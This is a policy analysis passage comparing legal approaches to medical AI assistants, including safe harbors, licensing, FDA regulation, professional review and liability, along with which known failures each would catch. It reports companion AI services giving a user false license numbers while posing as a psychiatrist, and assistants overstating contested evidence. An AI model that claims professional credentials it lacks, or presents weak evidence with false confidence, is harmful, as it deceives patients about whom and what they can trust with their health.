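Companies worry that unpredictable verdicts will make them withdraw useful features. A safe harbor is meant to prevent this by protecting a company from some lawsuits if it meets set conditions. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which would shield AI developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor uses their product with a client. In return, developers would have to publish documents about how their models work and what their limits are. The protection would not depend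 on the models' accuracy, and it would not cover an assistant that a patient uses alone.

A safe harbor for research summaries could ask for more. To qualify, an assistant might have to:

- link every claim to a passage that supports it
- check each cited paper for retraction
- state which patients a trial excluded
- publish its error rates from an independent test

The wording of a citation standard would greatly affect which assistants could meet it. OpenEvidence would probably meet a standard that required only that references be real, but even the best model in the test by Zhang and colleagues would have failed one that required full support for every claim.

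The usual objection is that companies would do only what the standard requires, leaving injured patients without a remedy. A legislature could reduce that risk by treating compliance as strong evidence of care instead of granting complete immunity. A patient could then still win by showing that the company knew about a particular fault.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers the duty | A plain literature summary (request 1) | Cost to people without a doctor |
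|---|---|---|---|---|
| License AI | A federal office or board; state boards in some bills | Deciding on care without a clinician's review; any clinical use, for Patel and Blumenthal | Mostly free, but a tool for doctors might need certification | High at first, lower if licensed AI reaches their area |
| Regulate as devices | FDA | Intended medical use; duties grow with risk | Free, if the maker keeps it separate from advice | Moderate: fewer features or higher prices |
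| Punish false credentials | Boards, attorneys general and courts | A false claim or implied license | Free, unless the assistant claims a license | No loss of access, but little protection |
| Require a professional | The clinician, with boards checking | Advice for one person | Free under OpenAI's wording; less clear under the AMA's | Highest |
| Rely on liability | Judges and juries | An injury | Free until someone is hurt; a safe harbor could set citation standards | Depends on how many questions companies stop answering |

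All five would leave request 1 largely unrestricted, at least for the public. That fits free speech law, but most of them also do nothing to make summaries more accurate. One of the AMA's June policies is an exception. Under it, the AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence attribution and validation in software that supports clinical decisions. The standards would apply to the cardiologist's assistant but not the patient's, though a developer that met them for the cardiologist's could easily use them for both.

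### Which measured failures each proposal would catch

A rule restricting the use of professional titles would cover the false license numbers that five companion services gave Jaxon White. A medical exam for models might not screen out this behavior, because a model can answer medical questions well and still play a psychiatrist when a user asks it to.

Multiple-choice exams would also miss overgeneralized summaries, because they don't require the model to write a summary. FDA's proposed benchmarks would do better, because they count false confidence about contested evidence as a safety failure. The AMA's attribution standards and a citation safe harbor target the same fault, and would catch it if reviewers checked that the cited study supports each claim, not only that the reference exists.

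The FDA's benchmarks include recognizing emergencies, but results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that scores would depend heavily on the wording of the cases and the format of the answers. A regulator would have to standardize both before setting a pass mark, preferably to match how people really type.

The problems users had in the Oxford trial would show up only when real people use the product. Bergman's supervised period or the FDA's more demanding clinical studies could reveal them. A clinician who asks about the stent would catch them one patient at a time.

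Requiring a professional to review AI answers is less effective against wrong answers that sound convincing, because doctors often accept them too. The override records Public Citizen proposes would at least show a board which clinics never reject an AI answer.

Liability addresses a failure only when the patient discovers it. Someone who has a major bleed after an assistant failed to mention AQUATIC may assume the bleeding was bad luck and never go back to check the chat.
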